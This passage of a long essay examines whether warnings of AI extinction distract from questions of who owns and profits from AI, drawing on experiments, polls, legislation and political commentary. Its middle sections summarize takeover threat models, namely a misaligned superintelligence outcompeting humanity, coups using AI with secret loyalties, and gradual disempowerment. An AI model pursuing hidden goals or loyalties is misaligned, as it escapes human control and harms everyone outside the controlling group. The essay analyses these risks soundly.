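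Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely, whichever headlines they had seen. Oddly, they rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms. Perhaps they did not picture everyone dying, or perhaps they rated harms such as job losses so high on the ten-point scale that they had little room to rate extinction higher.

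A writer on the forum LessWrong concluded from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true" (*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*). Hoes said more cautiously, in a University of Zurich news release, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, which leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

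The experiments also leave out most of what the depoliticization charge is about. Hoes and Gilardi list 19 outcomes, including support for AI policies, willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI, and the perceived power of AI. None is explicitly about ownership or profit. A question about policy might touch on the companies, and job losses, among participants' most pressing concerns, do divide owners from workers. But the critics' argument depends on people blaming AI more and its makers less after reading about extinction, and the researchers did not ask whether they do.

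A rating scale also lets people give both extinction and biased software ten out of ten, even though they have limited time to campaign against them. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank the dangers, but their published test of distraction uses the ratings.

The extinction headlines in the experiment did not replace other headlines either, because the control group read nothing. On a newspaper's front page, a story about extinction takes space from another story. The experiment therefore tests whether one worry drives out another in a reader's mind. Even if it doesn't, coverage of extinction might still displace coverage of other concerns.

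Five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage. By February 2024 the control group had already lived through the open letters, the Senate hearings and the Bletchley summit, so the experiment measured the effect of slightly more exposure to familiar warnings. A small effect might grow with repetition, or people might stop noticing the warnings.

### The weakest of six messages

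A later study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), did force people to choose. It examined which messages would make Americans sign a petition about AI or contact a politician. The researchers take the danger of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want the result they got.

The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Each respondent therefore saw each message about three times. Because respondents had to choose between messages, they could not say that everything was extremely worrying.

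Messages about jobs were the most persuasive, followed by those about children. The three messages about children did almost equally well. Weapons scored in the middle. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

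This result counts against the view that talk of extinction crowds out the public's other worries. If the extinction frame had that power, it should have done well when people saw it beside its rivals, but it did worse than all of them, even after more than two years of prominent warnings. However, three messages cannot represent everything one might say about extinction, and a story can hold people's attention without making them want to sign anything.

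The public's indifference may also matter less than it seems. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when voters do not rank an issue highly, elites and institutions mostly determine the policy. A warning that persuades very few voters could still take up the time of the officials who write the rules, an effect the message test did not measure.

The test's results are discouraging for critics who want to talk about ownership. Inequality, the theme closest to their concerns, also did poorly, except among people aged 25 to 34, who responded to it more strongly than other age groups did. The extinction messages can hardly have crowded it out within the test, since they performed worst.

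Focus groups suggested another obstacle. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This would count as depoliticization in Wood and Flinders's sense, because people were treating a conflict between employers and workers as a matter of personal effort. It can happen without any talk of extinction. Other participants readily named opponents, such as one from Illinois who complained that rich people and "tech bros" see only money in AI.

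### The public agenda

Polls show little sign that extinction has displaced other worries. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation, report that 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. More respondents thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind than thought they did (42 per cent to 33). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same year, 71 per cent of Americans feared that AI would permanently put too many people out of work.

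Concern about loss of control had stayed near 60 per cent since 2023. Some polls found growing concern about particular harms such as job losses and deepfakes, but Trippenbach and colleagues saw no strong evidence that concern about extinction was growing. AI as a whole ranked low when people compared it with war, climate change and unemployment.

Internet search data support the same conclusion. Hardly anyone searched for "AI extinction", even after the open letters and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers were covering suicides that families blamed on chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that search data are volatile, but in this case a present harm led people to search for regulation.

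None of this can prove that talk of extinction had no effect. Suppose that polls showed concern about jobs rising from 50 to 57 per cent over two years in which warnings of extinction also became more common. Those polls couldn't show whether concern would otherwise have reached 60 per cent, which would mean the warnings displaced three points of concern, or only 54, which would mean the warnings added three.

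The release of a powerful new model complicates matters further, because it can make people more worried about their jobs and about losing control of AI at the same time. Polls taken before and after the company warnings of September 2026 would be especially hard to interpret, since the warnings coincided with share sales and a lot of other AI news. If concern about company power rose or fell that month, nobody could tell from the polls alone which event was responsible.

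A better design would use a survey already under way when an unexpected warning appeared. People who answered the day before should resemble those who answered the day after, so a difference in their answers would probably come from the warning. This design would still measure only the immediate effect.

Whether press coverage shows extinction pushing other concerns aside depends largely on whether one counts the stories about those concerns or their share of the total. A newspaper might run 100 stories a month about harm from AI, none of them about extinction, and a year later run 300, of which 60 are about extinction. The share on other harms would have fallen from 100 per cent to 80, but their number would have risen from 100 to 240. Critics of extinction talk could cite the fall in share, and its defenders could cite the rise in number. It would be easier to detect what Wood and Flinders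 call societal depoliticization by counting only the stories about who owns and profits from AI, and checking whether that number fell as stories about extinction increased.

### Laws and money

Some scholars think the fear of extinction is already directing policy. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) gives several examples. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement's warning before the European Parliament. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the statement, later chaired a working group on the European code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft a bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests and made large companies liable for catastrophic harm.

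These examples show that people who fear extinction have had influence, but talk of extinction is a distraction only if other concerns lose out. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* notes that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on extinction risk. He said SB 1047 might burden the state's AI companies, and that it focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller ones that could be just as disruptive. The bill would also have made the companies pay for harm they caused, so it is a poor example of a warning that protects owners.

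Another of the examples is mistaken. Bareis and colleagues write that ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and the American vice-president, JD Vance, helped bring the existential-risk agenda into the centre of policymaking. But Andreessen is one of that agenda's best-known opponents. *The Stories We Govern By* uses his manifesto to illustrate the opposite view, that worry about such risks is itself harmful because it slows technology down.

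*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev) also examines President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The paper argues that this threshold treats danger as a matter of computing power and pushes aside labour and the economy. The philosophical analysis cites the same order as evidence that talk of extinction does not distract from other concerns, because the order also dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement.

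The disagreement arises because the order worded some instructions more strongly than others. It placed its firmest duties on the makers of large models. The Department of Labor only had to publish principles and best practices, which employers could ignore. On competition, the order merely encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider using its existing powers.

Distraction and the limits of presidential power are both possible reasons for the difference. The Defense Production Act let Biden demand information from companies, but new duties on employers would generally have needed Congress, and he could not simply order the Federal Trade Commission, an independent agency, to act. To show distraction, a critic would need evidence that officials had stronger labour measures available and dropped them.

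The order of events is clearer for the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, two years before the extinction statement, and classed software for hiring and managing workers as high-risk. Negotiators later added duties for companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, and they kept the category for employment software. In this law, attention to powerful models added to attention to work, though neither part changes who owns the models.

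Oldenburg and Papyshev also describe the United States after January 2025, when the new administration presented AI as a race the country had to win and regulation as an obstacle. This offers a rough test of whether fear of extinction had been keeping ownership off the agenda. If it had, ownership should have had a better chance once that fear lost influence in the White House. Instead, the focus moved to the race. A change of government alters many things at once, so one case cannot settle the question, but it suggests that fear of extinction was not the main reason ownership was left out.

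There is less evidence on funding. According to the philosophical analysis, organisations working on AI ethics continued to raise money, and some grants support this. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. But these donors had already decided that present harms mattered. A fairer test would follow donors who had no settled view before 2023, or governments that had to divide one research budget between present harms and extinction risk.

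### Were the executives powerful already?

Some versions of the distraction claim are about who gets to speak. The philosophical analysis examines each of the claim's alleged effects separately, including whether it would distract anyone from present harms even if talk of extinction did cause it. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he is not neutral.

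Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. The authors argue that ChatGPT's success both attracted investors and alarmed people who worry about extinction, so investment and alarm rose together without one causing the other. This is plausible, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from the warnings.

Tests from 2024 to 2026 show little sign that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline because the failure was already damaging the brand. That July, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted to distract the public with talk of danger would have less reason to keep its staff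 quiet about it.

The authors argue that rich industries have long dominated debates about their own regulation. Tobacco and energy companies did so while playing down the dangers of their products. Executives therefore don't need to warn of a risk to dominate a debate, and the prominence of AI executives probably comes from wealth and power they already had.

The guest list for a forum in Washington gives some support for this. In September 2023, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held a closed forum on AI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg attended along with Altman and Musk, although no leader from Meta had signed the extinction statement. Running a very large technology company was apparently enough to be invited.

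Critics can answer that Congress also calls witnesses it does not trust. In 1994 members of Congress put seven tobacco executives under oath and asked each one whether nicotine was addictive. At the Senate hearing of May 2023, by contrast, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the new rules himself. Altman replied that he loved his current job. The tobacco executives were rich too, but by 1994 no senator would have offered them the job of regulating their industry. Wealth may explain why Altman was at the hearing, and his frankness about the danger may help to explain why senators treated him as an adviser. The two causes can work together, and the philosophical analysis does not measure how much each contributes.

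Its last step is the view that attention is often not a fixed quantity, though there are some trade-offs. For example, someone concerned about bias might want companies to spend money on cleaning their training data, which someone concerned about extinction might consider useless.

### What nobody proposes

All of this evidence concerns issues that people raised, so critics of depoliticization can reply that power also works by keeping some proposals from being made. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that a group can exercise power by confining public debate to issues that are safe for it. Legislators could pay plenty of attention to present harms such as deepfakes and bias, as well as to extinction, and never ask whether a few companies should own the most capable models.

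The closest thing to evidence for this in the AI literature is a review by Bareis and colleagues. They searched two large databases of academic journals in September 2024 and ended up with 81 papers on existential risk from AI. At least two of them read each paper. Almost none of the papers discussed the material, institutional or economic conditions on which the feared systems would depend. One of the few exceptions, by Leggett, compares a machine beyond human control to an economy in which companies pursue only a return on capital.

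Bareis and colleagues call this kind of omission strategic ignorance, but the review cannot show that it is strategic. They searched for phrases such as "existential risk" and "rogue AI", so they would have missed a paper on who owns the data centres unless it also used such phrases. Specialists also leave things out all the time. An engineer who writes about why bridges collapse will seldom discuss who collects the tolls. The omission becomes a political problem if governments take advice from these authors and hardly anyone else, but a review of journals cannot establish whether they do.

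An idea's absence from debate is hard to interpret because it can have many causes. Few politicians were proposing public ownership of large software companies before 2023 either, so talk of extinction cannot have removed the idea from the agenda, though it might have helped to keep it off. And if critics treat every debate that omits ownership as proof of hidden power, no observation could count against their claim.

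In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson got round this difficulty by comparing two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana that were about equally polluted. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, passed a law against air pollution in 1949. Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, did not pass one until 1962, although the company had done little open lobbying. Since people next door had complained about the same smoke much sooner, Crenson had reason to think that Gary's silence had a cause.

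A similar study of AI would need countries or states that use AI about equally but where people have heard more or less about extinction. If legislators' proposals to break up AI companies, tax their gains or take them into public ownership came later and less often where warnings were most common, that would support the critics. Good comparisons may be hard to find because warnings in English reach most of the world.

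Records of how laws were drafted would also help. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that their study does not explain how stories about AI reach policymakers, and they recommend interviewing the people involved. If officials had struck a measure on ownership from a draft and noted that catastrophic risk was more urgent, that draft would be much better evidence than the absence of such a measure from the final text.

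Testing this among the public would require only a small change to Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Their participants rated statements the researchers had written, so they didn't have to think of any concerns themselves. Researchers could instead show people the headlines, ask an open-ended question about what the government should do about AI, and count how many people mention ownership, profits or control of the companies.

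If 10 per cent of people mentioned these things after reading nothing, and 7 per cent did after reading about extinction, researchers would need about 1,350 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Hoes and Gilardi's third study had only slightly fewer people in each group, if they divided its 4,800 participants equally. Adding a group that read about companies building a technology that might kill everyone would show whether any drop in mentions came from the subject of extinction or from leaving out the companies.

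## The reply that some AI dangers spare no class or nation

The experiments and polls since 2024 show how people respond to warnings of extinction, but they can't settle the argument that defenders of those warnings make about the danger itself. Defenders argue that an AI system that escapes human control stops serving its owners, so the company or country that wins the race to build it gains nothing. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the boldest version of this case. Yudkowsky had called for a shutdown in *Time* two years earlier, and Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their publisher calls superintelligence a "global suicide bomb", presumably because it would also kill whoever built it.

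AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out their reasoning, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Engineers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until its outputs look right, and they cannot read its goals from the numbers.
2. Training rewards outward behaviour, so a system may end up pursuing something else. Evolution favoured people who liked sweet food because it kept them alive, and people then invented sucralose, which is sweet but has no nutritional value.
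3. A superintelligence would therefore almost certainly pursue goals that nobody chose, and would use up resources that people need. It would not have to hate anyone. People destroy the forests of orangutans without wishing them harm.
4. It would win any conflict, because it could think faster than people and copy itself.
5. None of this depends on who built it.

The argument's political force comes from the fifth step. An owner profits from a machine only while it does what he wants. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, any group that builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques kills "everyone, everywhere on Earth", as Ethics Unwrapped quotes them. A shareholder, a socialist who would prefer a public laboratory, and a general who fears China would then all have the same reason to stop. The usual excuse for hurrying, that a rival would otherwise build it first, would also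 fail, because the group that built it first would die with everyone else.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that "humanity" must conceal somebody's interest. But it depends on control failing for every builder, and a reviewer for Lawfare objected that the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to align an AI system with human goals, whether a misaligned one would overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The first matters most for politics, because if one company does learn to control a superintelligence, nobody goes extinct, but the company's owners have an obedient machine more capable than any government's staff. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, describes three possible futures that worry AI researchers: a "machine god" that obeys Elon Musk, one that obeys the Chinese Communist Party, and one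 that obeys nobody. The shared-risk reply covers only the third. So people who think Yudkowsky and Soares are right about how capable the machines will be, but too gloomy about control, have more reason to ask who owns them.

### Extinction as a charge against the owners

Some writers on the left accept that the danger is real and blame the owners of AI companies for it. Lovely (2024), in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, wrote that companies in pursuit of riches were "externalizing risks the rest of us never agreed to bear". A firm externalizes a risk when other people bear it, as a factory does when it empties its waste into a river. Lovely treats extinction as a possible effect of profit-seeking. Chris Harman had explained the nuclear arms race in much the same way.

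Lovely's evidence is mostly about haste. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google declared a "code red", loosened its limits on risk and released its own chatbot, Bard, which employees had called "a pathological liar". Google's founders had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind years before, and in 2017 DeepMind's founders tried to break away because they worried about what Google would do with their inventions. Google raised their pay and they stayed. Lovely also quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, as saying he did not think intentions mattered much under such competition.

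Lovely also answered the suspicion that large companies spread the fear of extinction to advertise their products. Of the nearly 700 people who had signed the 2023 statement by the time he wrote, only one ran a publicly traded company, and none worked for Amazon, Apple or IBM. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, told him that worry about extinction was "a very anti-industry belief to have", because if it is correct, the law should restrict the companies very strictly. Lovely disclosed that he had once received a grant from a fund that Open Philanthropy supports, but anyone can check the list of signatories.

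Lovely ended by describing the conflict as "capitalism versus humanity", which is too simple. A developer at a leading company told him that its leaders wanted profit mainly to raise funds, since they expected AI to make money unnecessary. Other builders want glory, and governments want better weapons. A state laboratory racing a foreign rival might cut the same corners, as Soviet arms makers did even though they had no shareholders. Still, the slogan shows that "humanity" can name one side in a conflict. Schmitt would have objected that this puts the opponents outside humanity, but Lovely identifies them by their companies and their money, so readers can see whom he is accusing.

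Some of those opponents do not regard human extinction as a loss. The Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called efforts to prevent it "speciesist", and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the methods that train today's systems, said that "we should not resist succession" by machines. Most people do object to extinction, so even a harm that would kill everyone, including Page and Sutton, can divide people. Yoshua Bengio told Lovely that he would make it a crime to build AI systems that are designed to have their own interests and are able to overpower people.

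Lovely complained that socialists had said little about any of this. Dan Kagan-Kans repeated the complaint in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* (February 2026). He quoted The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1 to show that left-wing magazines had settled on the idea that chatbots merely predict or rearrange words. He thought this led to a strange view of work, in which employers are replacing people with machines that cannot do the job. It also left little to campaign for. N+1 had forecast in autumn 2025 that the AI bubble would burst and that progress, "already slowing", would stall, but three much more capable models came out within weeks.

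Four magazines that an author picked cannot show how common a view is, and Aftermath's reviewer complained that Kagan-Kans raised credible doubts about the technology without answering them. Bracy, writing as a progressive in *The Critics are Right*, accepted that the left risked losing the argument. In the dispute over depoliticization, critics do not need the "word predictor" view, and it makes their case harder. If AI can do very little, it matters less who owns it. Critics can still object to the electricity it uses and the savings people lose if the bubble bursts, but they will struggle to argue that control of such a limited technology is among the most important political questions.

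Kagan-Kans named Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, as an exception, and so did Hayward (2026) in the New Statesman. In his Wall Street Journal article *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders lists job losses, teenagers' friendships with chatbots, surveillance, deepfakes, electricity bills and extinction as reasons not to rush, and accuses a few billionaires of rushing to increase their own wealth and power. On 3 September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face a "corporate death penalty", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's Senate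 office.

Sanders answers all four questions. He says everyone is in danger, the companies create the danger, billionaires gain from it, and the people ought to decide. He uses "humanity" in the same sentence as "Big Tech oligarchs", which is the clearest counterexample to the view that species-level framing must hide the conflict. The bill is narrower than the speech. The office's outline covers dangerous systems but not who owns or profits from permitted ones. To address the gains, Sanders relies on another bill, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which would halt data centre construction until national safeguards are in place. A board of AI experts would also advise the new agency, so some decisions would move to specialists, as they do with interest rates. Elected legislators would still have passed the ban.

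### Six dangers and four questions

Sanders can list job losses and extinction together because he opposes both, but they harm different people. The table applies the four questions to six dangers common in warnings about AI.

| Danger | Who would be harmed? | Who creates the danger? | Who gains from taking the risk? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control ending in extinction | Everyone | Companies and governments that train the systems | Owners, staff and users, until it happens | Company boards, unless governments step in |
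| Engineered pandemic | Possibly everyone, but poor people more | An attacker, and firms whose tools help the attacker | Firms that save money on safeguards | The attacker; firms and regulators decide on access |
| Great-power war | People in the warring countries first; far more if it goes nuclear | Rival governments and armed forces | Arms suppliers, and leaders who hope to dominate | A few heads of government |
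| Seizure of power with AI's help | Everyone outside the ruling group | Leaders of a company, an army or a state | The same leaders and their supporters | The same leaders |
| Gradual disempowerment | Workers first, perhaps everyone in the end | Competing firms and governments | Owners and consumers, perhaps for decades | Many people decide small parts; nobody decides the whole |
| Mass job loss | Workers and their families | Employers and AI suppliers | Shareholders, and customers if prices fall | Employers, within labour and tax law |

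Loss of control works as Yudkowsky and Soares describe. In an engineered pandemic, AI helps someone make a dangerous germ by supplying knowledge that used to take years of training. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that AI tools could already fill in some steps missing from textbooks and search engines, and might supply all of them within two or three years. A germ could reach any country, but it does not endanger everyone equally. In the first months of the pandemic, the Covid-19 death rate in the most deprived parts of England was about twice that in the least deprived, according to the Office for National Statistics. A far deadlier germ would narrow that gap only if savings, spare rooms and good hospitals no longer protected the people who had them.

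AI could cause a war between great powers in at least two ways. A government that expected its rival to gain an unbeatable lead might attack first, or automated weapons might leave commanders too little time to discover that an alarm was false. As with the missiles of the 1980s, people in the target countries would suffer first, but a full nuclear exchange would also kill people far from those countries.

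The shared-risk reply does not apply to a seizure of power with obedient AI, because the people who seize power intend to benefit and will if they succeed. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone who wants to take over a state has always needed other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to sign, but AI systems that replaced them might not refuse. The paper describes three ways a small group could exploit this. A leader could build an AI workforce loyal to himself, someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later buys, or a group could keep the strongest planning and hacking abilities for its own use.

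Gradual disempowerment, a danger that Jan Kulveit and colleagues named in a 2025 paper, can happen without anyone intending it. They argue that institutions serve people partly because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, institutions need people less, which weakens workers' power to strike and citizens' power to withhold taxes. Each step may look sensible, and a firm that keeps its human staff may lose to a competitor that replaces them. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Matthew Butterick makes a related point by comparing the concentration of capital to the river that carved the Grand Canyon, which did not have to care about the dirt it carried away. The comparison illustrates the lack of malice, but the concentration of capital, unlike gravity, depends partly on laws that legislators can change, such as tax and company law.

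Mass job loss is the most ordinary of the six, and it sets the interests of workers against those of owners. In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, Sanders suggests that AI could cut an employer's labour costs by 80 to 90 per cent. If a company replaces 1,000 workers, each paid $60,000 a year, with AI that costs a fifth as much, the workers lose $60 million a year, less whatever they earn elsewhere. The AI supplier receives $12 million, and the other $48 million goes to the company's owners, or to its customers if competition forces prices down. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that investors in the largest AI companies are counting on such a transfer from labour to capital.

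Only extinction falls on everyone about equally. The worst pandemics and nuclear wars come close. Job loss affects people unequally from the start, and gradual disempowerment might begin like job loss and end nearer to extinction. Seizures of power are a particular difficulty for defenders of the shared-risk reply, because a permanent world tyranny counts as an existential risk under Ord's definition but still has winners. The reply justifies talk of a danger to all humanity when the danger is extinction, but speakers who use "existential risk" in the broad sense cannot assume that everybody would lose.

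Even when an AI disaster would threaten everyone equally, people can have unequal reasons to accept the risk. An AI company's owners and staff collect money and prestige for years before any disaster, while most other people get much less.

### Gas masks and land in Big Sur

Malm and Hornborg replied to Chakrabarty that the rich would have lifeboats as the climate changed. Their reply raises the question of whether the rich would also have them in an AI disaster. Smith quotes a 2016 New Yorker profile in which Sam Altman said he had "guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water", as well as Israeli gas masks and a large piece of land in Big Sur, on the Californian coast, that he could fly to. An AI "that attacks us" was among the disasters he said he was preparing for.

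The supplies would help much more against some dangers than others. Potassium iodide protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, so it might help after a nuclear attack. Antibiotics do not work on viruses, but remote land with stored food would be a very good place to wait for a vaccine, and someone who can hire a pilot and a doctor is better protected than a nurse who has to go to work. Nothing on the list would stop a superintelligence that was trying to take the planet's resources, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what such a machine could do, Altman's land would give him at most a few more days.

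By contrast, money fully protects people from mass job loss, and shares in an AI company may even make their owners richer by rising as wages fall. In a slow disempowerment, shares would also protect their owner for a long time, perhaps for life. But a share is a claim that courts and police enforce. If states no longer needed people's consent or taxes, shareholders would depend on the goodwill of institutions that had little reason to honour their claims. Rich people therefore have a reason to worry about the later stages, though they could reasonably expect to sell their shares, spend the money or die before then.

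The effect of wealth is hardest to predict in a seizure of power. Wealth could buy a place among the winners, but a ruler with an army of obedient machines would not need rich allies and could take their property. Rulers have done this even with human police. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when he fell out with Vladimir Putin's government, and he lost his oil company and spent ten years in custody. The rich are not a single group here, because the owner of the winning system and the owner of a supermarket chain could end up on opposite sides.

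So Malm and Hornborg would be right about most of the dangers in the table but wrong about the first, extinction. Critics who say that the powerful always escape have to explain how the powerful would escape extinction, and anyone who replies that everyone faces the same risk should specify which of the six dangers they mean.

### Inequality as a risk factor

Safety researchers have written more about concentrated power in recent years. *AI-Enabled Coups* came from Forethought, a research group that the longtermist philosopher William MacAskill helped found. David Krueger, who suggested the one-sentence statement of 2023, co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment. Another co-author, Deger Turan, had told Lovely that people working on safety and those working on ethics needed bridges between them.

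In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk arrives in one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms. Manipulation, surveillance, insecure software and economic disruption each weaken a society until it can no longer absorb a shock it would once have survived. For example, a cyberattack on the power grid might disrupt a country with trusted officials for a week but cause one without them to collapse.

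If Kasirzadeh is right that existential risks can accumulate, there is much less reason to treat present harms and extinction as competing concerns, because some present harms would be early stages of the catastrophe. AlgorithmWatch similarly describes a route to disaster through weakened democracies. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is hard to test, since societies have survived a great deal of surveillance and unemployment and nobody knows how much is too much. If it is right, some people would lose their jobs or their privacy years before the rest noticed anything, whereas a decisive catastrophe may harm everyone at once.

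A critic may still object that this gets the priorities backwards. A clerk who loses her job in the third year has suffered a harm whether or not society collapses in the twentieth. If researchers count her loss only because it makes a collapse more likely, their view has the same problem as maxipok: it treats inequality as one more risk to the species, and would give them no objection to inequality that was perfectly stable.

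People can oppose something for two reasons at once, as a doctor might campaign against overcrowded housing both because it spreads tuberculosis and because she thinks it unjust. The distinction matters only when the two reasons support different remedies, and the remedies in *AI-Enabled Coups* address only one of the reasons for concern about AI. The paper recommends that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that auditors search for hidden loyalties, and that governments buy from several suppliers so that no single group has sole access to the strongest systems. If a country did all of this, five companies might still own every important system, watch one another closely, and keep nearly all the profit. The danger of a coup would be much lower, but the conflict between the companies' shareholders and the clerk would be unchanged.

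The shift towards studying power therefore answers part of the charge very well. Researchers who name company heads, generals and presidents as possible usurpers treat AI as an issue on which people's interests conflict, and their work centres on who decides. They say much less about who gains when nobody breaks the law, and critics still have reason to complain about that.

### What opponents could sign together

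On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as they had in 2023. So did Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, who served in the Obama and Biden administrations; Prince Harry; the businessman Richard Branson; and a retired chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff.

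People who disagree about taxes, immigration and trade unions could sign the text because they had to agree only on what to stop. This common frame helps because neither American party can easily dismiss a demand that Bannon and Rice both support. Critch and Krueger had feared that the danger would become tied to one party, as climate change did in the United States. In The Blaze, a conservative columnist's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI* made the same kind of appeal across parties. The columnist thought the real divide was between citizens and "the systems built to control them".

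The 2025 statement was also more political than the 2023 one. In a short preamble, its drafters said that leading AI companies were trying to build superintelligence, and they listed economic obsolescence, the loss of freedom and, last, extinction among the possible results. They asked for a prohibition, which would cost the companies money, and they gave the public a veto. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the 2023 statement, did not sign this one.

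But the veto is vague. The text does not specify whether buy-in means a vote in Congress, a referendum, opinion polls or the agreement of people in other countries, and each would give power to different people. It also leaves open what happens once the conditions are met. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public approved, a private company could build it and own it. Presumably some signatories would welcome that and others would be appalled. Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban, which would bind later voters unless they repealed it, so even people who favour prohibition disagree about how long the public should be free to change its mind.

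Thompson had asked peace campaigners to set aside their "secondary differences", and Raymond Williams had noticed how readily people who agreed about a catastrophe put off choosing a policy. A single-issue coalition can answer this criticism more easily than a party can. Farmers and environmentalists who oppose the same pipeline do not need to agree on farm subsidies. Their agreement misleads people only if they present the pipeline as all of energy policy, and the 2025 signatories did not claim that superintelligence was all of AI policy.

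The coalition faces a harder problem if it recruits people through their grievances about work. In the message test of October 2025, messages about jobs persuaded Americans best and messages about extinction worst. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recommends acting on much the same insight. It reports that a protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. It also reports that safety advocates had long feared that talk of ordinary concerns would push extinction off the agenda. This fear is the distraction claim in reverse, and it has as little evidence behind it. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing alliances for the campaign group Humans First, said that jobs and similar worries were what people were "feeling right now", and that this didn't mean they disbelieved in the larger danger.

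This is probably sound advice on recruitment. But a ban on superintelligence would still let companies sell much less capable systems that are good enough to answer a telephone. A call-centre worker who joined the campaign to save her job could still lose it after Congress passed the ban.

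## Who gains from running a risk that everyone bears

People who would gain more from AI have more reason to accept a danger that everyone shares. Economists can calculate how large a risk of death a person should accept for a given gain. Their calculations can show this conflict of interest, or hide it by averaging across people.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; a version published in *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024), Jones considers how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. In the simplest model, each year of running the AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of ending human life. People can stop running it at any time, keep their gains and face no further danger.

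The society should carry on as long as another year's growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. Jones takes a year of life to be worth about $250,000 to an average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year, so it is worth roughly six years of consumption. A 1 per cent chance of losing that is an expected loss of 6 per cent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain from growth. The society should therefore start, and stop once its people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption to them.

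How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value, which economists call the curvature of utility. Jones tried three degrees of it:

| Value of extra wealth | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
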